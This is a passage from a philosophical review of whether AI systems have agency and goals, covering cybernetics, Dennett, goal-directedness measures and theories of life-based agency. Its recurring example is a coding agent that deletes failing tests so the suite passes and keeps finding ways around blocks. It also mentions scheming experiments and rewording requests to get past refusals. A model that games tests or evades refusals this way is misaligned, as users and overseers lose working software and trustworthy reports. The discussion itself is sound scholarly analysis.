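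The argument about moving parts was stronger in 2017 than it is now. A robot vacuum cleaner can't climb walls, and a Microsoft chatbot that learned racial slurs from Twitter users in 2016 could only tweet. A coding agent that can run commands on a computer connected to the internet is far less limited. Johnson and Verdicchio also acknowledge that an instruction may enter a robot's memory "indirectly by means of machine learning". In that case the designers chose the training, but they may not know what instruction resulted.

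They could give up the claim about control and keep the claim about responsibility. Someone who releases a few rabbits on an island doesn't control where the descendants dig, but is still to blame for the ruined crops. In *AI, agency and responsibility*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) moved to a position that gives artefacts a larger role. They discuss the Volkswagen fraud, in which software in diesel cars reduced emissions when it detected an official test. They say the software had causal agency, because the fraud could not have worked without it, while the people had intentional agency. Johnson and Verdicchio thus accept part of Latour's point but still attribute intentions only to human beings.

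### Tracing a chatbot's refusal

If a user asks a chatbot how to read an ex-partner's email without the password, and the reply is "I can't help with that," it is hard to say who or what refused.

When a chatbot refuses to help someone break into an account, the wording of its refusal comes partly from its training text. That text includes both polite refusals and guides to breaking into accounts, so a base model could continue the request either way. Staff at the company wrote a policy against helping with unauthorised access, perhaps with the law and press coverage in mind, and turned it into guidelines for annotators. The annotators, often contractors, compared pairs of answers and marked the refusal as better than instructions for breaking in.

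Those choices became training data for a reward model, which gave refusals of this kind high scores, and further training on those scores made refusing more likely. Later, the business that runs the chatbot adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. These might include an instruction to discuss only banking. The user's wording also matters, so an administrator who explains that an employee has left and the firm needs its invoices might get a helpful answer.

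Johnson and Verdicchio would find people at every step and say that the company refused. Latour could count the reward model and the system prompt as actors, because changing either might change the reply. Suchman might ask about the word "I", which makes a long chain of work look like one speaker's decision. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, would call the refusal the outcome of a political process, meaning a contest between people who want different things, here the company, its business customer and the user. Dai accepts that a model's prompt and fine-tuning could count as its "motivational state" on a thin definition of agency, but thinks that definition offers little help in deciding who should be held responsible for the result.

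None of these people decided to refuse this particular request, which the annotators never saw, so tracing their decisions doesn't fully explain the refusal. One way to find out what training left in the network is to vary the wording. If the chatbot also refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program, it may be reacting to a single word. If it answers that harmless question but declines to help with the break-in even when the user disguises the request as fiction, translates it into Welsh or splits it into innocent-looking steps, its behaviour would look organised around preventing a certain outcome, which is much closer to having a goal. The same people and decisions could be behind the chatbot in both cases.

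### Agency as something people ascribe

Timaite and Castelle think it is a mistake even to ask what is in the network. They argue that agency is a status that people give to one another, and sometimes to other things, when holding them to account, and is never a property of an individual thing.

To find out how AI researchers use the word, they searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "language agent", read the most-cited results, and followed the citations backwards and forwards. They chose a few definitions they considered typical and compared six from the 1990s on a grid. The grid records whether each definition places agency in an individual, and which elements of flexibility and accountability it includes. Flexibility and accountability are dimensions taken from the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing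 it to accomplish something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent and ask for its reasons, and that it has rights and duties to act. For example, a waiter who brings the wrong soup has flexibility because he could have brought another one, and accountability because the customer can complain.

All six definitions included control and design. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's also included anticipation and obligation, because he expected an agent that received a favour to return it. None included praise, blame or the right to act. Timaite and Castelle conclude that the concept of agency in this research is incoherent. But they hand-picked the six definitions, so these can't show how common such thinking was. And leaving out accountability makes a definition incoherent only if accountability is part of what agency means, which is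 the point in dispute. An engineer could reply that these papers used the same word for a different concept.

Linguistic anthropologists can study agency through the way people speak, without examining what happens inside the supposed agent. In some languages, "boy" takes a different grammatical marker in "the boy threw the rock" than in "the boy fell". Alessandro Duranti showed in his work on Samoan that such grammar can reveal whom speakers regard as agents, and in what situations. English speakers can more easily avoid saying who acted, as politicians do with "mistakes were made". Laura Ahearn, another linguistic anthropologist, concluded that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured", and that researchers should study how people in particular places and times understand it. Timaite and Castelle infer that it makes no sense to say that AI systems are becoming "increasingly agentic".

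Grammar is good evidence of what speakers believe, but a Samoan speaker can be wrong about who threw the rock. Timaite and Castelle's criticism of AI safety research seems to depend on such mistakes being possible. They object to experiments in which researchers tell a model that it wants to achieve something, then report that it schemed to get it. They argue that these researchers have already treated the model as an agent, and compare them to the witch-doctors of the Azande, a people of central Africa, who used divination to find the hidden intention behind a misfortune. The complaint is fair where the prompt supplies the goal. Yet Timaite and Castelle also write that language models "indeed are agents, but only for these researchers". If being treated as an agent were all there was to agency, nobody could attribute too much of it to anything, so neither these researchers nor someone who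 falls in love with a chatbot would be making a mistake.

Timaite and Castelle also offer a stricter standard, "social licensing", a term they take from the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues (2024). A society grants only some entities the status of agents, and not everyone has the authority to grant it. Their example is California, which licensed self-driving cars for limited purposes and also revoked such permission. They predict that talk of AI agency will make sense only when people or the law consistently hold the systems accountable. They ask users whether they would blame an AI agent, accept its explanations, or give it a present and expect one in return. If these ideas sound absurd, they say, the systems are not agents yet. Coding agents have since become ordinary working tools, but people still don't exchange presents with them, which suggests that engineers and anthropologists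 were asking about different things.

Licensing solves the problem of mistaken ascription, but only by relying on facts about the machine. A regulator who licensed a car that could not detect cyclists would be making a mistake, however many people treated the car as a competent driver. Officials test a car before licensing it because the licence doesn't create the abilities it certifies.

### Chan and colleagues accept the worries and reject the conclusion

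Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, agree with critics that talk of AI agency can mystify the technology, hide exploited workers and distract from human responsibility. But they "reach the opposite conclusion" and argue that these dangers are why researchers need to examine the agency of AI systems, since people who rule it out in advance will not notice when they hand over their own agency to machines.

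Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that make a system more agentic, but decline to say where agency begins. A system has more agency if people give it a task without specifying how to do it, if it affects the world without a human in between, if it acts as though designed or trained to achieve a measurable objective, and if it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. For a literature review, a person using a search engine types each query, chooses the papers and writes the summary, while a more agentic system receives only the topic and does the rest. Many factory robots run for long periods without supervision, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making, so the paper calls them autonomous without calling them agents.

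Johnson and Verdicchio's sentence about designers' control is one of the claims Chan and colleagues set out to rebut. Developers who specify a task but not the method can't foresee everything the system will do, even if the code has no bugs. Chan and colleagues think the developers are still responsible, as an employer can be liable for carelessly hiring someone who goes on to cause harm. They also cite survey research in which people shown fictional AI robots tended to hold the developers morally responsible. That is some evidence against Casper's and Hornborg's fear, although companies that build real systems have lawyers and press officers who can try to shift the blame.

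Timaite and Castelle cite Chan and colleagues' article as an example of treating agency as a quantity. The two sides disagree less than it seems. We can count the steps a coding agent takes between human approvals, and that number can rise. Timaite and Castelle could accept the count without calling it a measure of agency. Chan and colleagues don't show that such a system has goals of its own. They ask only whether it acts *as if* someone designed or trained it to reach an objective, and a well-made thermostat meets that criterion. The need to watch for a danger is also not evidence that the danger exists. Their argument is a good reason to investigate AI agency, but it doesn't settle whether AI systems have it.

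### If agency is relational, can a system still have goals?

Critics often argue that AI systems have no goals because agency is relational, but whether this follows depends on what "relational" means. If it means that people confer the status of agent, then agency resembles being a weed. A dandelion is a weed only because gardeners don't want it, but it grows towards the light whether they want it or not. Similarly, users and courts may decide whether a coding agent counts as an agent, but it tends to keep trying until the tests pass whatever they decide.

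Suchman's version, in which agency belongs to an arrangement of people and machines, raises a harder problem. A language model without its scaffolding can't open a file or run a test, so it may be wrong to say that the model by itself is pursuing anything. But a property can be real and still depend on its surroundings, as an object's weight depends on which planet it is on. If the model, the loop and the tools together keep working to repair a login page, the combination may have a goal that no part has alone. One could also say that the software company has the goal. Both may be true, as a football team can be trying to win while its striker is trying to score. So anyone who claims that an AI system has a goal should specify which parts they mean and what would happen without the others.

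Johnson and Verdicchio's argument is instead about the relation between a goal and the person it came from. Shepherds breed and train sheepdogs for their own purposes, but a dog that runs around a fallen tree to head off a stray ewe is still trying to get the ewe into the pen. Some philosophers would say that the dog can have goals because it is alive, and that a machine with the same history could not. They would need a separate argument about life, because history doesn't distinguish the dog from the machine.

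Timaite and Castelle tie agency to accountability, which is different from having goals. A wolf stalking a deer pursues a goal, adjusting its path whenever the deer moves, but nobody asks the wolf for its reasons. People can also be accountable for outcomes they never aimed at, as when a government minister has to resign over the error of an official she has never met.

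## If a system acts as if it had a goal, does it have one?

A homing torpedo turns when its target turns, as a wolf does when chasing a deer. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) concluded that such a torpedo is "intrinsically purposeful". Pickering traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it (*The Birth of Cybernetics*). The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

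Rosenblueth and his co-authors proposed studying a thing by its inputs and outputs, ignoring what is inside. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation to something else. A clock runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition, so its behaviour is not purposeful. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls the next correction. A snake may strike at a frog too fast to correct its aim, so its strike is purposeful but not teleological.

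*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* uses a car's cruise control to show how feedback works. The driver sets it to 65 miles per hour. If the speedometer reads 70, the device calculates an error of minus 5 and closes the throttle until the error disappears. It can't detect hills or headwinds, yet it holds the car's speed through both. None of this requires a future event to cause a present one, the idea that had discredited talk of purpose in science.

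Feedback can also fail in similar ways in machines and people. If a machine overcorrects, it swings further past its target each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with the movements of patients with a damaged cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected to almost all of this. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, a motionless object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless process without implicitly relying on a human purpose.

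The second objection is the serious one. If a torpedo misses, runs out of fuel and ends up on the seabed, why say its goal was to hit the ship rather than to reach the seabed? One answer is that navies buy torpedoes to sink ships, but that is a human purpose, as Taylor suspected. A better answer is that the steering responds to the ship and not to the seabed. To confirm this, we have to know what the torpedo would have done if the ship had been somewhere else, and we can't learn that from a single run.

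Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier essay. They asked what difference it would make to our analysis of a car chasing a man if a mechanism were steering instead of a person (quoted in *The Things We Do*). The man's best plan of escape would be the same, but the difference would matter a great deal to a court. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that both sides largely accepted the idea of feedback. They disagreed about ignoring the inside of the machine and about the word "teleological".

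### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett's intentional stance offers a way to decide when to interpret something as having a goal. He argued that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when they pick out a real pattern in its behaviour that lets us predict it better, or with much less effort, than the alternatives.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the idea with cases adapted from Dennett. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws give the path directly. The intentional stance works better for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of its move-choosing network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

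Dennett argued that goals are more than a convenience for observers who can't do the physics. He imagined Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker phoning in an order for shares. They would still miss something if they didn't see that the broker could have used other words, or another phone, with the same effect on the market. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises Dennett's view as roughly that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only about how well that description models it. So for Dennett, a system whose behaviour fits the description well has goals in the only sense there is. Philosophers who think that goals are mental states that cause behaviour require more than a good fit.

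### The triviality objection

We can find a goal for any behaviour if we choose the goal after seeing the behaviour. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If a stone rolls down a hill and stops at a fence, we can write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that path and 0 to every other, and the stone's path maximises it. Crook mentions the same problem with the theory of revealed preference, which economists use to infer people's preferences from their choices. Every uncoerced choice then satisfies the chooser's preferences by definition, even when the chooser is a smoker who tries to quit and fails.

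More careful definitions don't remove the problem entirely. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes asking whether a system's physical workings are *consistent* with its having beliefs and a goal and acting rationally on them. (A POMDP is a standard mathematical model of making decisions with incomplete information.) But *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that even the conditions for consistently interpreting a system as a reasoner with beliefs are relatively weak, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) concludes that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent. Researchers who study "as-if" agency can accept this because they treat the intentional stance as optional, but it is more of a problem for an engineer who wants to know which goal a particular program has.

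One reply is based on simplicity. A utility function built to fit the stone's path has to list the whole path, so it is no shorter than a record of what happened, and it doesn't help predict the path of the next stone. By contrast, "it wants to win" briefly describes how a game-playing system behaves across millions of games.

The other reply is to intervene. If we move the fence ten metres downhill, the stone rolls ten metres further, so it wasn't aiming at the old stopping place. One could rewrite the function to reward stopping wherever the fence is, but removing the fence would show that the stone doesn't have that goal either, since it does nothing to find another fence.

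### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the appeal to simplicity into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and considers two kinds of explanation. A "device" follows a direct rule, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An "agent" has a utility function and usually takes the action that serves it best. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

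P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible devices or agents. In the most general version, an explanation that takes *n* bits to write down gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A utility function that lists the stone's entire path would get almost no weight.

They tried a much simpler version on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only goals they considered were to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classed as an agent,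 because no simple rule would have got it there. Random movement fitted both explanations badly, and was given a 0.92 probability of being a device.

The answer also depended on which explanations the observer considered. One triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. It was clearly an agent if the observer allowed for changes of goal, but otherwise the device explanation fitted better. Orseau and his co-authors accept this dependence and call the probability subjective. A sceptic could add that they chose the four goals and the list of simple rules themselves, so the odds are only as reliable as those choices.

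### Would it adapt?

Even a clever analysis of what a system does may not show whether it has a goal. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as anything could, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. They therefore propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

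In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes the way it meant to only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it goes left, 0.30. The experimenter then changes the set-up so that the cheese is on the right only 10 per cent of the time, which swaps these two figures, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse is after the cheese, it will start going left, but if it simply likes turning right, it will keep doing so.

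This test rules out the rock and many invented utility functions, but the investigator must know what to vary and whether the system has had a chance to learn of the change. The investigator must also separate particular events, such as one slip on the ice, from "mechanisms", such as how slippery the ice is. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, object that one can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanisms, and that the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them.

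### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott and colleagues propose a score instead of a yes or no. They start with a suspected goal and work out how a system pursuing it would behave at every possible level of competence. At each level, they assume the most random behaviour that would achieve that much utility on average, so they assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. They then find the level that best predicts the system's actual behaviour, and the score is how much better that prediction is than a random guess. They call it "maximum entropy goal-directedness" because entropy is their measure of randomness.

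They score a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the system did. The training loss for language models uses the same measure with a minus sign. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a system faces a single choice between two actions, with utilities of 1 and 0, and picks the better one 90 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that action a probability of 0.9, and its average score is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. Random guessing gives each action a probability of 0.5 and scores ln 0.5, about −0.693. The difference, 0.368, is the system's goal-directedness.

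| How often the system picks the better action | Goal-directedness (nats) |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 90 per cent | 0.37 |
| 80 per cent | 0.19 |
| 50 per cent (random) | 0 |
| 10 per cent | 0.37 |
| Never | 0.69 |

One can read the score as an amount of evidence. If a system got nine of ten such choices right, that record would be about 40 times as likely under the 90 per cent prediction as under coin-tossing.

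The bottom half of the table looks odd because a system that always picks the worse action scores as high as one that always picks the better one. MacDermott and his co-authors defend this by arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be accidental than consistent success. They add that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

To avoid the triviality objection, the investigator leaves the system's own actions out of the utility function and counts only their effects. Otherwise, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation would get the maximum score for the goal of doing whatever it does. A system also scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect.

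In one of their experiments, a simulated agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal area while wind pushes it towards a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the goal area, the goal-directedness score of the best possible behaviour fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when they used an algorithm to find the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares alone, a narrower goal than the one the researchers had rewarded.

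*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* develops this difficulty with the example of a mouse that might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. All three goals predict the same path through an ordinary maze. An experiment such as offering bread can separate some of them, but there are always finer distinctions left to test. The calculation also becomes far harder with a second mouse. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the number of possible strategies to check grows exponentially.

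A low score may reflect limited ability rather than indifference, since a clumsy mouse can want cheese as much as an agile one. The same paper describes a method by Tom Everitt and others that first measures what a system can do and then measures how much of that ability it uses on a task. They have tried it on language models.

### Four machines under the three tests

The thermostat gets a different result on each test. For Orseau and colleagues it is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. For Kenton and colleagues it is not an agent, because an existing thermostat would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room. They do count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent, because its designers would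 have built it differently if they had known about the change. This is close to Johnson and Verdicchio's view of where a machine's goals come from. Yet a thermostat that always picks the setting that brings the room nearer to 65 degrees would get the maximum score of 0.69 nats per decision.

A chess engine looks more like an agent. The description "it is trying to win" is far shorter than the engine's code, and if one of 35 legal moves is best, an engine that finds it every time scores ln 35, about 3.6 nats, for that move. Whether the engine would adapt to a rule change depends on how it works. Suppose stalemate now counted as a win, and someone updated the engine's copy of the rules. A program that searches ahead would start aiming for stalemate, but a network trained to choose moves without searching would play as before until someone retrained it.

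With a chat model, it is hard to know which goal to test. We can't use "it wants to be helpful" to score an answer about a tax form until we spell out what helpfulness means, even though the phrase is as short as "it wants to win". MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. We would have to measure something outside the conversation, such as whether users file the right form.

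Kenton and his co-authors say that a trained system is generally not an agent by their definition, because its weights no longer change, although the process that trained it is an agent. This is less clear for a chat model. They count humans as agents partly because we can tell people that the consequences of their actions have changed, and we can tell a chat model the same thing. If it then answers differently, we could say either that it has adapted or that it has applied the same fixed rule to a new input.

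The coding agent is the best subject for these tests because it is easy to experiment on. Suppose it can respond to the login bug by repairing the code, deleting the failing test, or doing nothing, and that it always deletes the test. Repairing and deleting both make the test suite pass, so when the suspected goal is "the tests pass", the agent scores ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41 nats. An honest agent that always repairs the code gets the same score. When the suspected goal is "users can log in", the honest agent scores 1.10. The agent that deletes tests scores 0.41 again, this time because it reliably fails, and the optional minus sign turns that into −0.41. So a company couldn't tell from the score for passing tests which of the two agents it had bought.

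The researchers could learn more by changing the software so that deleting a test makes the whole suite fail, and telling the agent about the change. If the agent keeps deleting tests, it was following a habit, like the thermostat. If it switches to repairing the code, it was probably trying to make the suite pass all along.

### Reading a high score

A high score on any of these measures means that a goal summarises behaviour well in the situations tested. It doesn't show that the system represents the goal, since, as Crook notes, a system can behave as if it were maximising something without representing it. It also doesn't show how the system will behave in other situations. If passing tests and working properly always coincided for the software in the evaluation, the goals of passing tests and producing working software would predict the behaviour equally well. Their predictions would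 differ only when a customer used the product. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that looking inside the network may eventually do better. They also warn that a low score may only mean that the investigators measured the wrong thing.

Still, if having a goal means adjusting one's behaviour to bring about an outcome, then passing a wide range of such interventions is very good evidence of having one. Someone who grants that a coding agent passes them but denies that it has goals must require something besides the right behaviour. One possible requirement is that the goal be the system's own. A cruise control holds the car at 65 because the driver chose 65, but no one can set what the driver wants in the same way. Nahas (2025) argues in *Organisms as Agents* that cybernetic accounts fail for a related reason, because a goal has to originate in the agent it belongs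 to. The philosopher John Searle required understanding, which he thought a computer could lack however well it behaved.

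## Must an agent be alive or have purposes of its own?

Philosophers and biologists who think agency requires more than the right behaviour disagree about what a coding agent is missing. Some say it needs a purpose that nobody gave it, and others say it would have to be alive. A third group looks for the right kind of causes inside the system, and a fourth asks whether it can form and reconsider intentions.

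### Borrowed purposes

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that running a computer program is never enough to produce intentionality, the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a goal is about an outcome that doesn't exist yet. Searle imagined himself in a room, following a program's rules for answering Chinese questions in Chinese. He would be running the program, and his answers might be perfect, but he wouldn't understand a word of them. He concluded that anything with intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. On his view, a computer's states are about things only because people use them that way, and its purposes likewise come from the people who use it.

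Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, calculate how long a person would take to run the language model GPT-3 by hand. The model performs roughly 350 trillion arithmetical operations to read a 1,750-token essay and write a 250-token summary. A person taking ten seconds per operation and working 40 hours a week would need about 500 million years. They doubt that intuitions about a man in a room are reliable on this scale. That doubt is fair, but it doesn't show that the room would understand anything.

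Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, attacked the contrast between machines and people. His first example was a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Someone ships it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, which American mints once struck from the same stock as quarters. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, the internal state that used to mean "this is a quarter" now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and an American quarter counts as a fake. Searle could agree with this, since a vending machine's purpose depends on its owners.

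Dennett then asked readers to imagine wanting to see the twenty-fifth century. You freeze yourself in a capsule and build a robot to protect it until 2401. You'll be unconscious, so the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots according to plans it makes for itself. Some of those plans might take a century, and some might go against your interests. Anyone who thinks artefacts have only derived purposes must say that this robot has none of its own. But Richard Dawkins had described people as survival machines that natural selection produced to carry genes into the future. If the robot's purposes are merely derived, Dennett argued, then so are ours.

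Dennett himself raised the obvious reply that our purposes did not derive from earlier ones, because genes have no purposes and natural selection has no foresight. The engineers who build a coding agent, however, do have purposes. This difference between people and machines is real, but it concerns where a purpose came from. A sheepdog pursues a stray ewe in earnest even though it was trained to serve the shepherd's purposes.

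The idea of derived purpose also doesn't fit some of today's systems' behavior very well. When a coding agent tries to fix a login bug, its purpose plainly comes from the user. But if it deletes the failing test instead, neither the user nor the developers wanted that, so it isn't clear whose purpose this was. A follower of Searle can call it a malfunction, like a vending machine accepting a metal slug. That is convincing for a single odd action, but less so if the agent finds another way to get around the test each time somebody blocks the last one.

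### Being alive

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a reason to think that organisms have purposes in a way that machines don't. A stone goes on existing without doing anything, but an organism dies unless it keeps taking in matter and energy and rebuilding itself. Jonas wrote of metabolism in 1968 that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal."

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde quote this remark and turn the idea into a definition. They review definitions of an agent from computing, robotics and biology, and take the common core to be a system that does something by itself according to certain goals or norms. From this they draw three conditions: an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), be the active source of its interaction with them (asymmetry), and generate the norms by which that interaction succeeds or fails (normativity).

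Gas in a bottle has no individuality, because only the bottle holds it together. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the one acting. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body but don't serve any norm. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions, since it builds its own membrane, drives its own movement and needs the sugar to stay alive.

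Asymmetry is the hardest of these to pin down, because a body and its surroundings always affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues express it with three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment, and each changes depending on both. Q stands for the conditions under which they interact, and p for a subset of those conditions. In the third equation, the system itself changes p during some period T. For example, a person who dives off a cliff and a person who slips both fall under gravity and are hard to tell apart halfway down, but the diver used their own muscles to go from standing to falling.

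Their full definition explains individuality and norms together. An agent is a network of processes in which each one depends on another, helps keep another going, and would run down in isolation. Whatever keeps the network going is good for it, and whatever breaks it up is bad. The agent also adjusts its interactions with its environment in ways that help keep the network going. The processes needn't be chemical. They could be patterns of brain activity or social habits, so on this account being alive is enough for agency but isn't necessary.

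Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to ChatGPT. It fails on individuality because people build and maintain it, and its conversations leave no trace in the model. It fails on normativity because its loss function comes from outside and nothing is at stake for it if it answers badly. The result for asymmetry is mixed. They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on written notes. They accept that a language-model agent is more of a source of its own activity, because it keeps adding to the text that determines its next step. But they still call it an automaton rather than an agent, and describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks".

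Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence is out of date. They wrote that language models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them, but coding agents now run tests, detect that a change has failed and try something else. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that people still decided what counts as passing.

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) would drop the term "AI agent". He argues that organisms manufacture themselves and so set their own goals, while an algorithm's goals always come from somebody else. Engineers also keep software separate from hardware, so that one computer can run many programs. A cell has no such separation, because its genes code for the enzymes it needs to read those same genes. Jaeger grants that a program can simulate a self-producing system, but the program still wouldn't produce the computer it runs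 on.

Jaeger also says that organisms live in a "large world" of scarce and misleading information, where they must first work out what the problem is, while algorithms live in a "small world" where every problem is well defined. This part of his argument has held up badly. In 2023 he expected AI to be unable to cope with ill-defined problems and to rely on people to mediate its effects on the world for the foreseeable future. "Fix the login bug" is an ill-defined problem, and coding agents solve such problems on live computer systems without a person in between. If Jaeger replied that anything on a computer is well defined because it consists of digital data, then living in a small world would no longer imply any particular limit on what a system can do. None of this affects his claim that organisms make themselves and computers don't, because that claim isn't about performance.

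A link between self-maintenance and having goals is harder to show. Barandiaran and colleagues present their conditions as following from what existing definitions share, but one definition they quote, from the cognitive scientist Randall Beer, explicitly allows an agent to pursue "internal or external goals". They added the requirement that a system generate its own norms, arguing that otherwise an observer has to judge success on the system's behalf. That is a good reason to distinguish a bacterium from a thermostat, but engineers who use Beer's definition aren't making a mistake.

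People also pursue many goals that have nothing to do with survival, and a hunger striker pursues one that threatens it. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that people maintain an identity made up of habits as well as a body. They themselves, for example, struggle to write their article correctly because they identify as philosophers. This is plausible, but it weakens the connection with biology, since a machine might also develop self-sustaining habits. A coding agent that earned money, rented its own servers and would shut down if it couldn't pay for them would come closer to meeting the three conditions than any ordinary coding agent does. Yet it's hard to see why its attempts to repair a login page would be any more genuine than an ordinary agent's.

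The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues, in a view he calls biological naturalism, that consciousness probably depends on properties of living things, so computation alone is unlikely to produce it. Showing that goals also depend on life would take a further argument. Jaeger does think that agency depends on life, but he counts bacteria as true agents while denying that they have any cognition. So someone could accept either account and reject the other.

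### The right causes inside

The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that the computers of the 1980s lacked something essential, but he thought a machine could acquire it by learning. Dennett explains Dretske's reasoning with the example of a doorbell, whose ring normally indicates that someone is at the door. If a short circuit sets it off, we can call the ring misleading, but only because people installed the bell to announce visitors. Dretske was looking for inner states whose function doesn't depend on anyone's plans for them, and he thought an animal could develop such states by learning from experience.

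A thermostat and a rat illustrate the difference. When the metal strip in a thermostat bends in the cold, it switches on the heating because an engineer wired it to do so. A rat that gets food whenever it presses a lever after a tone develops a brain state that responds to the tone and triggers the press. The state comes to do this because pressing after the tone has brought food. Dretske holds that the rat's state guides its behaviour *because of* what the state indicates, so we can explain the behaviour by the rat's own reasons.

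Dretske wrote to Dennett that engineers could in principle create an artefact that acquired original intentionality, though not one that had it from the start. So although a chess engine with hand-written rules fails his test, one that learned by playing might pass.

Patrick Butlin made a similar case for existing systems in 2024. He argued that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to look ahead can act for reasons. A Go program that learns from its own games and searches through possible moves is one such system.

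Language models fit this account less neatly. In pre-training, a model's output can't affect the text it is predicting. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks is more like the rat's situation, because the results of running the model's code affect its training. A coding agent is therefore a better candidate for Dretske's kind of agency than a base model.

Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needed a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when the meaning is fixed, and he questioned whether there is one. Language models have something close to such a line, because developers normally stop changing the weights before release. Fodor's objection is therefore weaker for AI than for animals.

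Dennett raised the harder problem of how to decide what a learned state represents. A frog will snap at a lead pellet as well as a fly, so the signal from its eye might mean "fly" or only "small dark moving thing". Dennett thought that when the evidence supports two such interpretations equally well, there is no further fact about which is right, while Dretske thought there had to be a definite answer. A coding agent might likewise have a learned state that we could describe as representing either working code or passing tests.

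### Intentions, and plans of one's own

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models lack the intentions that give words their meaning. Their example is "A bat is stuck in the window". What the speaker had in mind determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, even if everyone listening assumes the other. To mean the animal, the speaker doesn't have to be able to describe the intention, as long as their thought about the animal explains why they spoke.

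Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a language model doesn't have even this much. Its tokens are common strings of characters, which needn't match units of meaning. "Bat" becomes the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the club. The same type of network can also process protein sequences or brain scans, so they doubt that a language model can register that its data are language. They say that if the model intends anything, it intends to predict tokens, which is what developers train it to do.

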